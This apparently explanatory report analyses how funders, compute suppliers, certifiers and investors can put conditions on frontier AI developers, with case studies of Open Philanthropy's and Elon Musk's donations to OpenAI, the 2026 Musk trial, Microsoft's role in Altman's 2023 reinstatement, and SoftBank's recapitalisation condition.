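# Conditional Funding, Compute Access and Third-Party Certification as Ways to Govern Frontier AI Developers

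## How funders, suppliers and certifiers can influence a developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that existing rules mostly require these companies to have some safety and security policy and seldom specify what it must achieve. But developers depend on other organisations, which can set their own terms.

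A new AI company might need about $100 million before it has anything to sell. It would also need chips in someone else's data centre and customers, such as a hospital group, willing to trust a firm with no record. An investor can ask for an independent director on the board, the data centre's owner for a safety test of each large model, and the hospital group for a certificate from an outside body. No law makes the company agree to these requests. Whether it does depends on how badly it needs each party and on what alternatives it has.

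### Four levers and a mandate

Conditional funding is a gift, grant or investment that the funder pays in full only if the recipient does something specified. Investors often split the money into instalments, called tranches, which can carry separate conditions. SoftBank, for example, made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI depend on a corporate restructuring.

Compute means the chips and data centres that a company needs to train and run AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries between developers and regulators, explains that developers often rent compute because the data centres needed for advanced models contain tens of thousands of specialised chips and are very expensive to build. When developers rent, the owner can write conditions into the lease.

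Certification is a third party's statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard, and a seal is a mark that a certified organisation may display to the public. A purchasing department can read the certificate to see what it covers, but most members of the public will see only the seal.

A developer can avoid a funder's conditions by raising the money elsewhere, and a compute supplier's conditions by renting other chips or building its own data centre. It can also skip certification if its customers don't look for it. But to avoid a mandate, which is a legal duty backed by penalties, it has to break the law or move out of the law's reach.

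### When a developer accepts a condition

Leverage is the power to make a developer accept a condition because losing the funder, supplier or certificate would cost it more. Let V be the value of the deal to the developer before it counts the condition, O the value of its outside option (its best alternative if the deal fails) and c the cost of the condition in money, delay or lost freedom. The developer gains by accepting when

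c < V − O

The right-hand side is a ceiling on what the provider can ask.

Suppose a first funder's offer is worth $100 million to the new company, after subtracting the value of the shares it would hand over. Nobody else will invest, and if the deal fails the founders can sell their early work for $20 million. They would therefore accept conditions that cost them up to $80 million. The funder wants an outside auditor to check every model before release, and the founders expect the delays to cost them $30 million. They accept, because the deal is still worth $70 million to them, compared with $20 million if they refuse.

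Now a second funder offers $95 million with no conditions. This raises the founders' outside option from $20 million to $95 million, which lowers the ceiling from $80 million to $5 million, so they refuse the audit even though the first funder's offer is still larger. The second offer is only 5% smaller, but it removes more than nine-tenths of the first funder's leverage.

An agreement between the funders would restore much of it. If the second funder also insisted on the audit, its offer would be worth $65 million, the first funder's ceiling would rise to $35 million, and the audit would go ahead. The inequality also applies to certificates, where V is the developer's business with the certificate and O is its business without one. In practice, negotiators can only guess roughly at these numbers, and each side has a reason to bluff.

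Growth usually raises O. A company with revenue can cover some of its own costs, more investors want to back it, and eventually it may own its data centres. There is some evidence from biotechnology, where small research firms have long traded control over projects for a larger company's money. *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997) examined 200 such contracts and found that the smaller party held more of the control rights when its finances were healthier. The effect of the project's stage at signing was less clear, so financial health seems to matter more than maturity.

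Conditions that a funder wins when money is scarce may not last. Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, studied 200 agreements that biotechnology firms entered into between 1980 and 1995. Agreements that firms signed when outside equity was scarce, and that gave most of the control to the corporate partner, did significantly worse than other alliances. The parties were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate them if markets improved. These contracts divided up control of drug research, not safety duties, so the parallel is loose. Still, the finding is discouraging for anyone hoping to bind an AI developer early, because a developer that grows enough for the condition to matter can probably also renegotiate it.

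### Conditions that hold

Leverage can get a developer to accept a condition, but the condition will have no effect afterwards unless the parties have written it in a form that someone can check. Someone can check whether a developer has published an outside test report thirty days before release, but not whether it "takes safety seriously". Lerner and Malmendier analysed 584 biotechnology research agreements to see how funders cope when they cannot specify what they are paying for. When the parties could not name a lead product candidate, the contracts tended to give the funder a right to terminate and broad rights over the intellectual property. A funder of AI research that cannot define "safe" in a contract might likewise want a right to terminate.

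A right to withhold funding is useful only if the funder can bear the consequences of using it, and foreign aid donors often cannot. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, used data on some 200 structural adjustment programmes, which gave countries money in return for promised economic reforms. Whether donors paid did not depend on the recipients' reform efforts. The agencies had already committed the funds, and spending the budget had become a goal in itself. Svensson proposed that donors commit one sum to a group of countries and divide it by relative performance, so that money withheld from one country could go to another. A chip supplier with a waiting list can similarly sell to other customers if it cuts off a developer, but a supplier with idle chips and loan repayments due would lose income it needs.

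Donors do sometimes suspend aid. *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?* reports a survey of senior officials from 23 aid agencies across 20 African countries, who were more willing to suspend aid when the offence affected their own agency's projects, when the agency paid directly into the government's budget, and when fewer people at home could block the decision. In Uganda, donors suspended over $300 million in 2012 after $11 million of their money disappeared from an account in the prime minister's office, but only a little over $100 million the next year in response to a law that punished some homosexual acts. If investors in AI behave similarly, they will punish misuse of their own money more readily than a safety failure that hurts strangers.

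Someone must also have standing, meaning the right to enforce the condition. Usually only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so if a funder overlooks a breach, the people the condition protects usually cannot sue. Outsiders have little more power over certificates. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, directs complaints about false claims of certification to the certifier that issued the certificate. ISO offers to help the parties talk but does not guarantee a resolution.

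### How certification works

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate companies. The American National Standards Institute's guide *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* classes these companies' work as third-party assessment because they are neither the organisation being certified nor one of its customers. An internal audit is first-party, and a customer's check on a supplier is second-party.

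TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification process* (2026) describes how this German certifier assesses management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control things like quality or environmental harm. In stage 1, the auditors read the client's documents and judge whether it is ready. If it is not, the process stops. In stage 2, they interview employees and examine whether the system works in practice. The certifier then reviews their findings and decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors carry out surveillance audits at least once each calendar year and must complete a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. They may also visit unannounced after complaints or serious incidents. When auditors find a fault, the client has six weeks to explain the cause and submit a plan to correct it. If the client does not correct the fault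 in time, the certifier refuses or withdraws the certificate. The international standard for certifiers requires both the two-stage audit and the surveillance visits, according to IAS (2021), an American accreditation body.

Withdrawing a certificate affects a client through publicity, because a private certifier cannot fine the client or close it down. Under the rules of IECEx, an international scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, a client that loses its certificate must stop all advertising that refers to it.

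Yearly audits suit a factory better than an AI company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to a model or the software around it can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

Certifiers can seek accreditation, which is approval from a higher body. This is usually the national accreditation body of the country where they issue the certificate, but ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the choice to the certifier. ISO also cautions that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily a bad one. Global ACI (2026) sits above the national bodies and took over from two older international organisations when it began work on 1 January 2026. Accreditation bodies that sign its recognition arrangement treat one another's programmes as equivalent, which helps a certificate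 from one country be accepted in another.

### Where a certificate gets its value

A certificate is worth having only if others, most obviously customers, treat its holder better. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent certification of AI. It starts from George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a careful firm cannot recover the cost of its care. The paper argues that publishing more information is a poor remedy, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and plaintiffs, while a silent rival avoids that risk. Investors have the same difficulty. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially,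 but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

Demand for third-party assurance could exist, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which built and tried out an assurance procedure, found that there are currently no incentives to go through one. Some developers also have few customers to lose. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise deployment. They suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy for fields such as health and defence. This would be a middle course between a general mandate and doing nothing, but it would not affect developers that sell nothing to governments.

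Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when things go wrong. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot price the risk because they cannot see which models their clients run or whether the risk controls their clients claim to have exist. A credible certificate would give insurers some of that information. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, though, because its market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' controls.

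Courts could also make certification more valuable. After an accident, a company may have to show that it took reasonable care, and Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit from before the accident to serve as evidence. The remaining benefit is reputation, which is the hardest to quantify and probably accounts for most of a seal's value.

### The case for and against voluntary levers

Supporters of private oversight first cite its advantages over government in knowledge and speed. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of current proposals, reports the same rationale: legislators understand these systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. A contract can change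 at the next funding round. Neither a contract nor a voluntary agreement, such as the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026, needs a legislature's consent. Private oversight also keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a purely private system would be inadequate, and want governments to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

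The most obvious objection is that developers can opt out. Careful companies then take on burdens that careless ones avoid, while the careless ones still put the public at risk. A certificate may even attract the wrong applicants, because the companies that most need to look trustworthy have the most reason to apply. This problem is known as adverse selection.

A subtler danger is capture, in which the checker comes to serve the company it checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the price of taking the readings. Independent checks showed that 29% of the auditors' reports falsely placed pollution below the legal limit. For a random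 half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a flat fee from a central pool, had a second team repeat some of the readings, and in the second year tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the changes were tested together, the experiment cannot show which of them had the most effect.

These audits were compulsory, and a plant that filed none risked closure, but the mandate alone had not kept the auditors honest. The solution was to stop plants from choosing and paying their auditors, which the researchers could do because the state regulator worked with them. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave. Brundage and colleagues already see a similar pressure in AI. Assessors need a developer's goodwill to examine its next model, so they have a reason to soften what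 they write about the current one. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none because the evidence is thin.

The provider's own interests sometimes match the public's. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI illustrates this with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas a company that insures the whole street gains from every house made safer. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work this way mainly for the everyday risks of using AI, and much less for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An investor may have no such reason to want caution. If its return depends on an early release, its funding conditions may well push the developer to go faster.

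## Two donors to OpenAI: Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on gifts. Its founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but in a court filing, OpenAI (2025) puts its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. Elon Musk, a co-founder who chaired the board with Sam Altman, gave about $38 million of this, according to Gonzalez Rogers' *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit Musk later brought. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, committed $30 million in 2017. Together, Musk's gifts and Open Philanthropy's commitment equal about half of the total contributions.

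Both donors wanted to influence OpenAI's development. Open Philanthropy got a seat on the board. Musk says he gave on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source (free for anyone to use and modify), but he had no written contract. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy no longer had the seat and OpenAI had a large for-profit arm. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024.

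### A grant and a board seat

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $10 million a year for three years, for OpenAI to spend as it saw fit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, especially from the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to make safety work more respectable in the field. It reasoned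 that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, so even a small chance of influencing it was worth a lot of money.

The grant page sets no safety target for OpenAI to meet before receiving the next $10 million. Open Philanthropy was represented on OpenAI's board by Karnofsky, who had one vote and could persuade the other directors but not block them. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which draws on tax filings and archived web pages, counts six directors at the end of 2017. OpenAI was listing eight by March 2019.

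Open Philanthropy probably could not have demanded much more. On its grant page, it counted OpenAI's significant other sources of revenue in the grant's favour, because it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget. That is sensible grantmaking, but it leaves the funder with little leverage. OpenAI could have refused a burdensome condition and carried on without the grant. A board seat for a sympathetic donor was a small concession, and start-ups routinely give seats to their main early backers.

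The two organisations were also unusually close. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and said that its high opinion of OpenAI rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, who included these two researchers. The ties probably made the partnership possible and may have helped Karnofsky learn what was going on inside OpenAI, but they are undesirable in an overseer who might have to threaten to stop funding.

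### The seat after the grant

The three-year term ended in 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until the autumn of 2021. He left because of a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother start Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Open Philanthropy, which had disclosed Karnofsky's relationship with her at the outset, lost its place on the board when he left.

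That September OpenAI appointed Helen Toner as a director. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an expert on AI policy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She had also worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat. A commenter on Loeber's essay disputes that Karnofsky had that power, arguing that the arrangement covered only three years and had long since expired. On this account, Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have insisted on her, and she could not have passed the seat on. The grant page does not settle the question, because the only term it gives is for the money.

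Toner, the last director whose seat could be traced to the grant, resigned in November 2023 after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. Toner (2023) wrote that the dismissal was about the board's ability to supervise the company and was not an attempt to slow its work.

Karnofsky was on the board in March 2019, when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary. That decision changed the nature of the organisation more than any other. There is no public account of what he argued for or how he voted.

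### Did the grant make a difference?

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the term, before deciding whether to renew. It intended to ask first whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and then whether OpenAI was still a leading research group and whether the two organisations still agreed on the important issues. It has not published an evaluation that answers these questions.

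People still disagree about the grant, and they have different information about it. Its defenders say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. According to a second-hand report, his board seat also led to specific improvements that confidentiality agreements keep secret. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

Critics think the grant sped OpenAI up. Without it, they argue, OpenAI would have had less money or would have had to accept worse terms from someone else, and AI progress would have been a little slower. They add that frontier research is unpredictable, so more money helps by paying for more attempts. If each attempt cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, the roughly $100 million that OpenAI's other donors gave between 2016 and 2020 would buy 100 attempts and a 63% chance of at least one success. A further $30 million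 would raise that chance to 73%. The cost and odds are invented, but the example shows how a minority donor could matter substantially.

The grant's effect depends on whether anyone else would have supplied the $30 million. One insider, who reviewed correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky, thinks somebody would have. By this account, OpenAI was certain to start with or without Open Philanthropy, and Altman would be glad to have its support but didn't mind if it declined. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. The grant might then even have slowed things down slightly. The insider is not neutral and the account can't be tested, but OpenAI's later success with investors makes it plausible.

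The money may also have mattered less than the endorsement, though neither effect can be measured. A grant from a funder known for worrying about AI risk signaled to other worried people that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. One defender of the grant guesses that recruits worried about AI risk brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than $30 million could have done, but believes that most of them would have gone to OpenAI anyway. Critics suspect that the endorsement also kept some people from objecting publicly.

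Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview, saying that much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He called it highly debatable whether OpenAI has been bad for the world.

If OpenAI could easily have found the money elsewhere (O was close to V in the earlier inequality), the grant did little harm, but Open Philanthropy also had little to threaten it with. In that case, whatever influence Karnofsky had must have come mostly from taking part in discussions and persuading people.

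### Musk's gifts

Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. At a hearing in 2025, the judge asked why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

Musk could point to OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which said that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable" and that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. But OpenAI could amend its own certificate. In April 2020 it replaced the words about open source with a promise to seek to distribute its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

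In 2017 the founders concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would take more money than donors would give. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, appeared to prefer a for-profit affiliate. On 20 September Musk lost patience and emailed them that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would provide no more money until they made a "firm commitment" to stay.

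This was conditional funding, in writing, from a donor whose money OpenAI wanted. But Musk had already given most of the $38 million, and the assurances he got in return were vague. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's. In private notes that November, Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie".

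Musk left the board in February 2018. His quarterly gifts had stopped in 2017, but he kept paying the rent, which came to almost $10 million more. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March. Gonzalez Rogers records that Musk answered neither, and that after the press covered the new company he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. The nonprofit then moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the subsidiary, and nobody seems to have told him. He made his last rent payment eighteen months after the announcement. The aid agencies that Svensson studied had the same trouble carrying out threats to cut off funding.

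### The charitable trust claim

Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone hands over property and shows that they intend it to serve a particular charitable purpose. The recipient must then use it for that purpose. A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create such a trust. Musk said he gave on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

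OpenAI answered that Musk's gifts came with no conditions. It pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted donations, and that Musk had access to them and never objected. The only restrictions his lawyers could name matched the aims in OpenAI's public documents, and those aims applied to every donor's money.

OpenAI also argued that Musk no longer owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that could receive tax-deductible gifts while OpenAI waited for its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets the tax deduction immediately, and the fund becomes the legal owner of the money. The donor can recommend a charity to receive it, but the fund does not have to follow the recommendation. In OpenAI's view, Musk had accepted the tax benefit and given up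 any right to complain about what happened next.

In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026 she sent the claim to trial. She held that Musk could sue even though he had given through intermediaries, since he had advised them to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She also held that his alleged terms could create a trust even though they resembled OpenAI's own mission, just as a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create one even though the hospital does medical research anyway. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had in fact attached those terms.

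Her ruling also dealt with who may enforce the terms of a gift. Traditionally only a state's attorney general could do so, because a charity serves the public and the attorney general represents the public. In 1964 California's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust. Gonzalez Rogers relied on a 2005 case in which a foundation had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. If the university did not meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The university failed to appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the foundation sue. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the case helps only donors whose contracts entitle them to get their money back if the conditions are broken, and Musk had no such right. The judge answered that the foundation had no such right either, since its money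 would have gone to another medical school.

Musk and Zilis had also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue on the public's behalf, but the office refused in April 2025. It wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). By then he owned a competing AI company, xAI. In June the office declined to reconsider. The attorneys general of California and Delaware held their own negotiations with OpenAI about its restructuring, in which Musk had no right to take part.

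### The 2026 trial

The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award damages that press reports put at $134 billion to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that his donations had come without conditions and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure, provided he controlled it. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and one, John Coates of Harvard, estimated that it had generated around $200 billion for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

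On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted it and said that substantial evidence supported it. Musk had filed in August 2024, and he could not sue over an alleged wrong that he knew of, or should have known of, before the cut-off date for that claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off as August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for the claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself.

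Musk maintained that he discovered the truth only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. That was hard to believe, because OpenAI had announced its subsidiary in 2019, and Musk himself had said publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

OpenAI won because the jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so they did not decide whether it had broken a promise. The verdict form told them to consider timeliness first and to go no further if the claims were late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case. The court therefore never ruled on whether Musk's gifts came with conditions, and the result gives future donors to nonprofit AI developers little guidance on that question.

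Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. But his suit also contains antitrust and other claims that the court has yet to decide, and a losing party normally has to wait for the whole case to finish before appealing. On 19 May his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the claims already tried, which would let him appeal at once. According to Mondaq, by the autumn of 2026 the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. (xAI's pending appeal against OpenAI concerns trade secrets.) In July the judge appointed a mediator for all claims without a final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute*, 2026). A settlement could therefore end the dispute over the gifts before an appeal court hears it.

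### What a donor would have needed

Clear written terms help donors. Open Philanthropy got the board seat it announced, while Musk spent years arguing about what people had meant in emails. But a contract that said only that OpenAI must "remain a nonprofit" might not have helped Musk much. OpenAI could have said it had complied, because the nonprofit still existed after 2019 and formally controlled the new company. To cover what OpenAI did, the contract would have had to forbid the nonprofit from transferring its staff and intellectual property without the donor's consent, a term few donors in 2016 would have thought to include.

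Open Philanthropy's claim to a board seat apparently ended when its grant did in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made OpenAI one of the most important companies in the world. A funder that cares mainly about what a developer does once its models are powerful needs a right that lasts until then, and a three-year grant is a poor way to get one. Musk's right to sue also expired, because he waited too long. If OpenAI had been required to notify him in writing of any change in structure, there would have been less room to argue about what he knew and when, though he also ignored the notices he did get.

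A donor who relies on the attorney general to enforce a gift's terms has no guarantee of help, because the attorney general can refuse or may prefer to negotiate without the donor. The Los Angeles professorship is a better model. Its donor named a purpose that a court could check and said where the money should go if the university failed. Naming a second recipient also gives someone other than the donor a reason to monitor how the gift is used. An AI developer would presumably resist such a clause, since it would have spent the money on salaries and computers by the time anyone invoked it.

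The best time for donors to ask for conditions was at the start, when the founders had announced $1 billion in funding but were collecting only a fraction of it. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than seven times what all of OpenAI's donors gave in five years. After that, neither Musk nor Open Philanthropy could have offered or withheld enough money to change OpenAI's plans.

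## OpenAI's investors: Microsoft and SoftBank

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment gave it rights that OpenAI's donors never had. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, describes an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as mergers and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the subsidiary's capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions alone. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

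Until then, OpenAI had switched suppliers fairly easily. It left Amazon for Microsoft in 2016, partly because it disliked Amazon's terms. The next year Microsoft decided it would lose too much money supplying computers for OpenAI's project to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, so OpenAI went to Google. The 2019 deal ended this freedom to switch, but it also made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, GeekWire reported. This left Microsoft's own AI teams short of computing power.

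Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. Before the 2023 deal, it pushed OpenAI to earn money. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had told her that reaching a goal of $100 million in revenue was important to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. No contract seems to have contained this target, but it worked much like a condition on a funding tranche. After ChatGPT became popular, Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for it, and Nadella said sooner was best.

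### Altman's dismissal and return

Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, and the board did not consult it before dismissing Altman on 17 November 2023. Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was due to hear the news.

OpenAI's employees reacted first. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours, as did its head of research and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of staff had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

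By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had been promised but had not yet received. Hundreds of employees said they would join Microsoft. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board voted to bring him back.

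Luciano-Adams' *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. An employee who resigned in protest would normally have given up a valuable stake in OpenAI, so the board could have hoped that most would stay. If Microsoft matched the stake, leaving would cost them little. The directors then had to choose between Altman and a company with hardly any staff. Ilya Sutskever, who had also voted for the dismissal, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

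The threat itself came from the employees, and Microsoft's offer would have had no force if they had been content to work for a new chief executive. They also had other places to go. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Some researchers had resigned before Microsoft offered anything, so a serious walkout was possible without the offer. But a rival would have had to find billions of dollars and enough computers within days. Microsoft already owned the data centres that OpenAI used, so its offer probably turned a damaging walkout into one that OpenAI could not survive.

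Toner lost her seat in the episode, so she is not a neutral witness. Nadella testified that he was trying to help the board regain control of its employees, and that he would have preferred not to hire them. Whatever his motives, Microsoft had influence that weekend because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. Its veto over major decisions had not given it a say in Altman's dismissal.

### Microsoft's part in choosing the new board

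While negotiating his return, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. GeekWire later obtained their text messages with the names unredacted. Nadella and Scott opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director.

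Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers still became one of the three initial directors. Nadella pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI could have ignored his suggestions. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. Microsoft therefore had influence over the choice but no legal veto, though Altman must have found it hard to ignore the company that was offering to employ his whole staff.

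Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted mature directors who would keep OpenAI from collapsing, and had proposed mostly business leaders. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reports that he told the press during the crisis that OpenAI's governance would have to change because "surprises are bad". That is a reasonable demand from an investor with $13 billion at risk, but it is also a demand for a board less likely to dismiss a chief executive whose candour it doubts, whatever the commercial consequences, as the old board had just done.

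### SoftBank's condition

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed on 31 March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes two payments, $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary had not completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026.

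A waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to the people with a claim on them. Since 2019, OpenAI's waterfall had capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for the nonprofit. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that year that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and therefore not very constraining. Recapitalising meant replacing these claims with ordinary shares, whose value has no upper limit.

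| | OpenAI meets the condition | OpenAI misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First closing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second closing | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Whole round | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |
| SoftBank's own share | $30 billion | $17.5–20 billion |

OpenAI thus stood to lose up to $20 billion, half of the round, although it could look for other investors to fill the gap.

SoftBank's own share is harder to work out because it planned to syndicate $10 billion to co-investors. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported that they would put in $2.5 billion at the first closing and $7.5 billion at the second, leaving SoftBank to pay $30 billion. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the second payment would shrink to $10 billion, and SoftBank would owe all of it because its terms did not allow co-investors' money to reduce that sum.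 Together with the $7.5 billion from April, SoftBank would pay $17.5 billion. Ghaffary's source put the total at $20 billion, apparently by counting the whole first closing as SoftBank's. Either way, SoftBank could withhold at least $10 billion of its own money.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December. By then co-investors had put in $11 billion, slightly more than planned, which brought the round to $41 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank's total stake came to about 11%.

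### How far the condition caused the change

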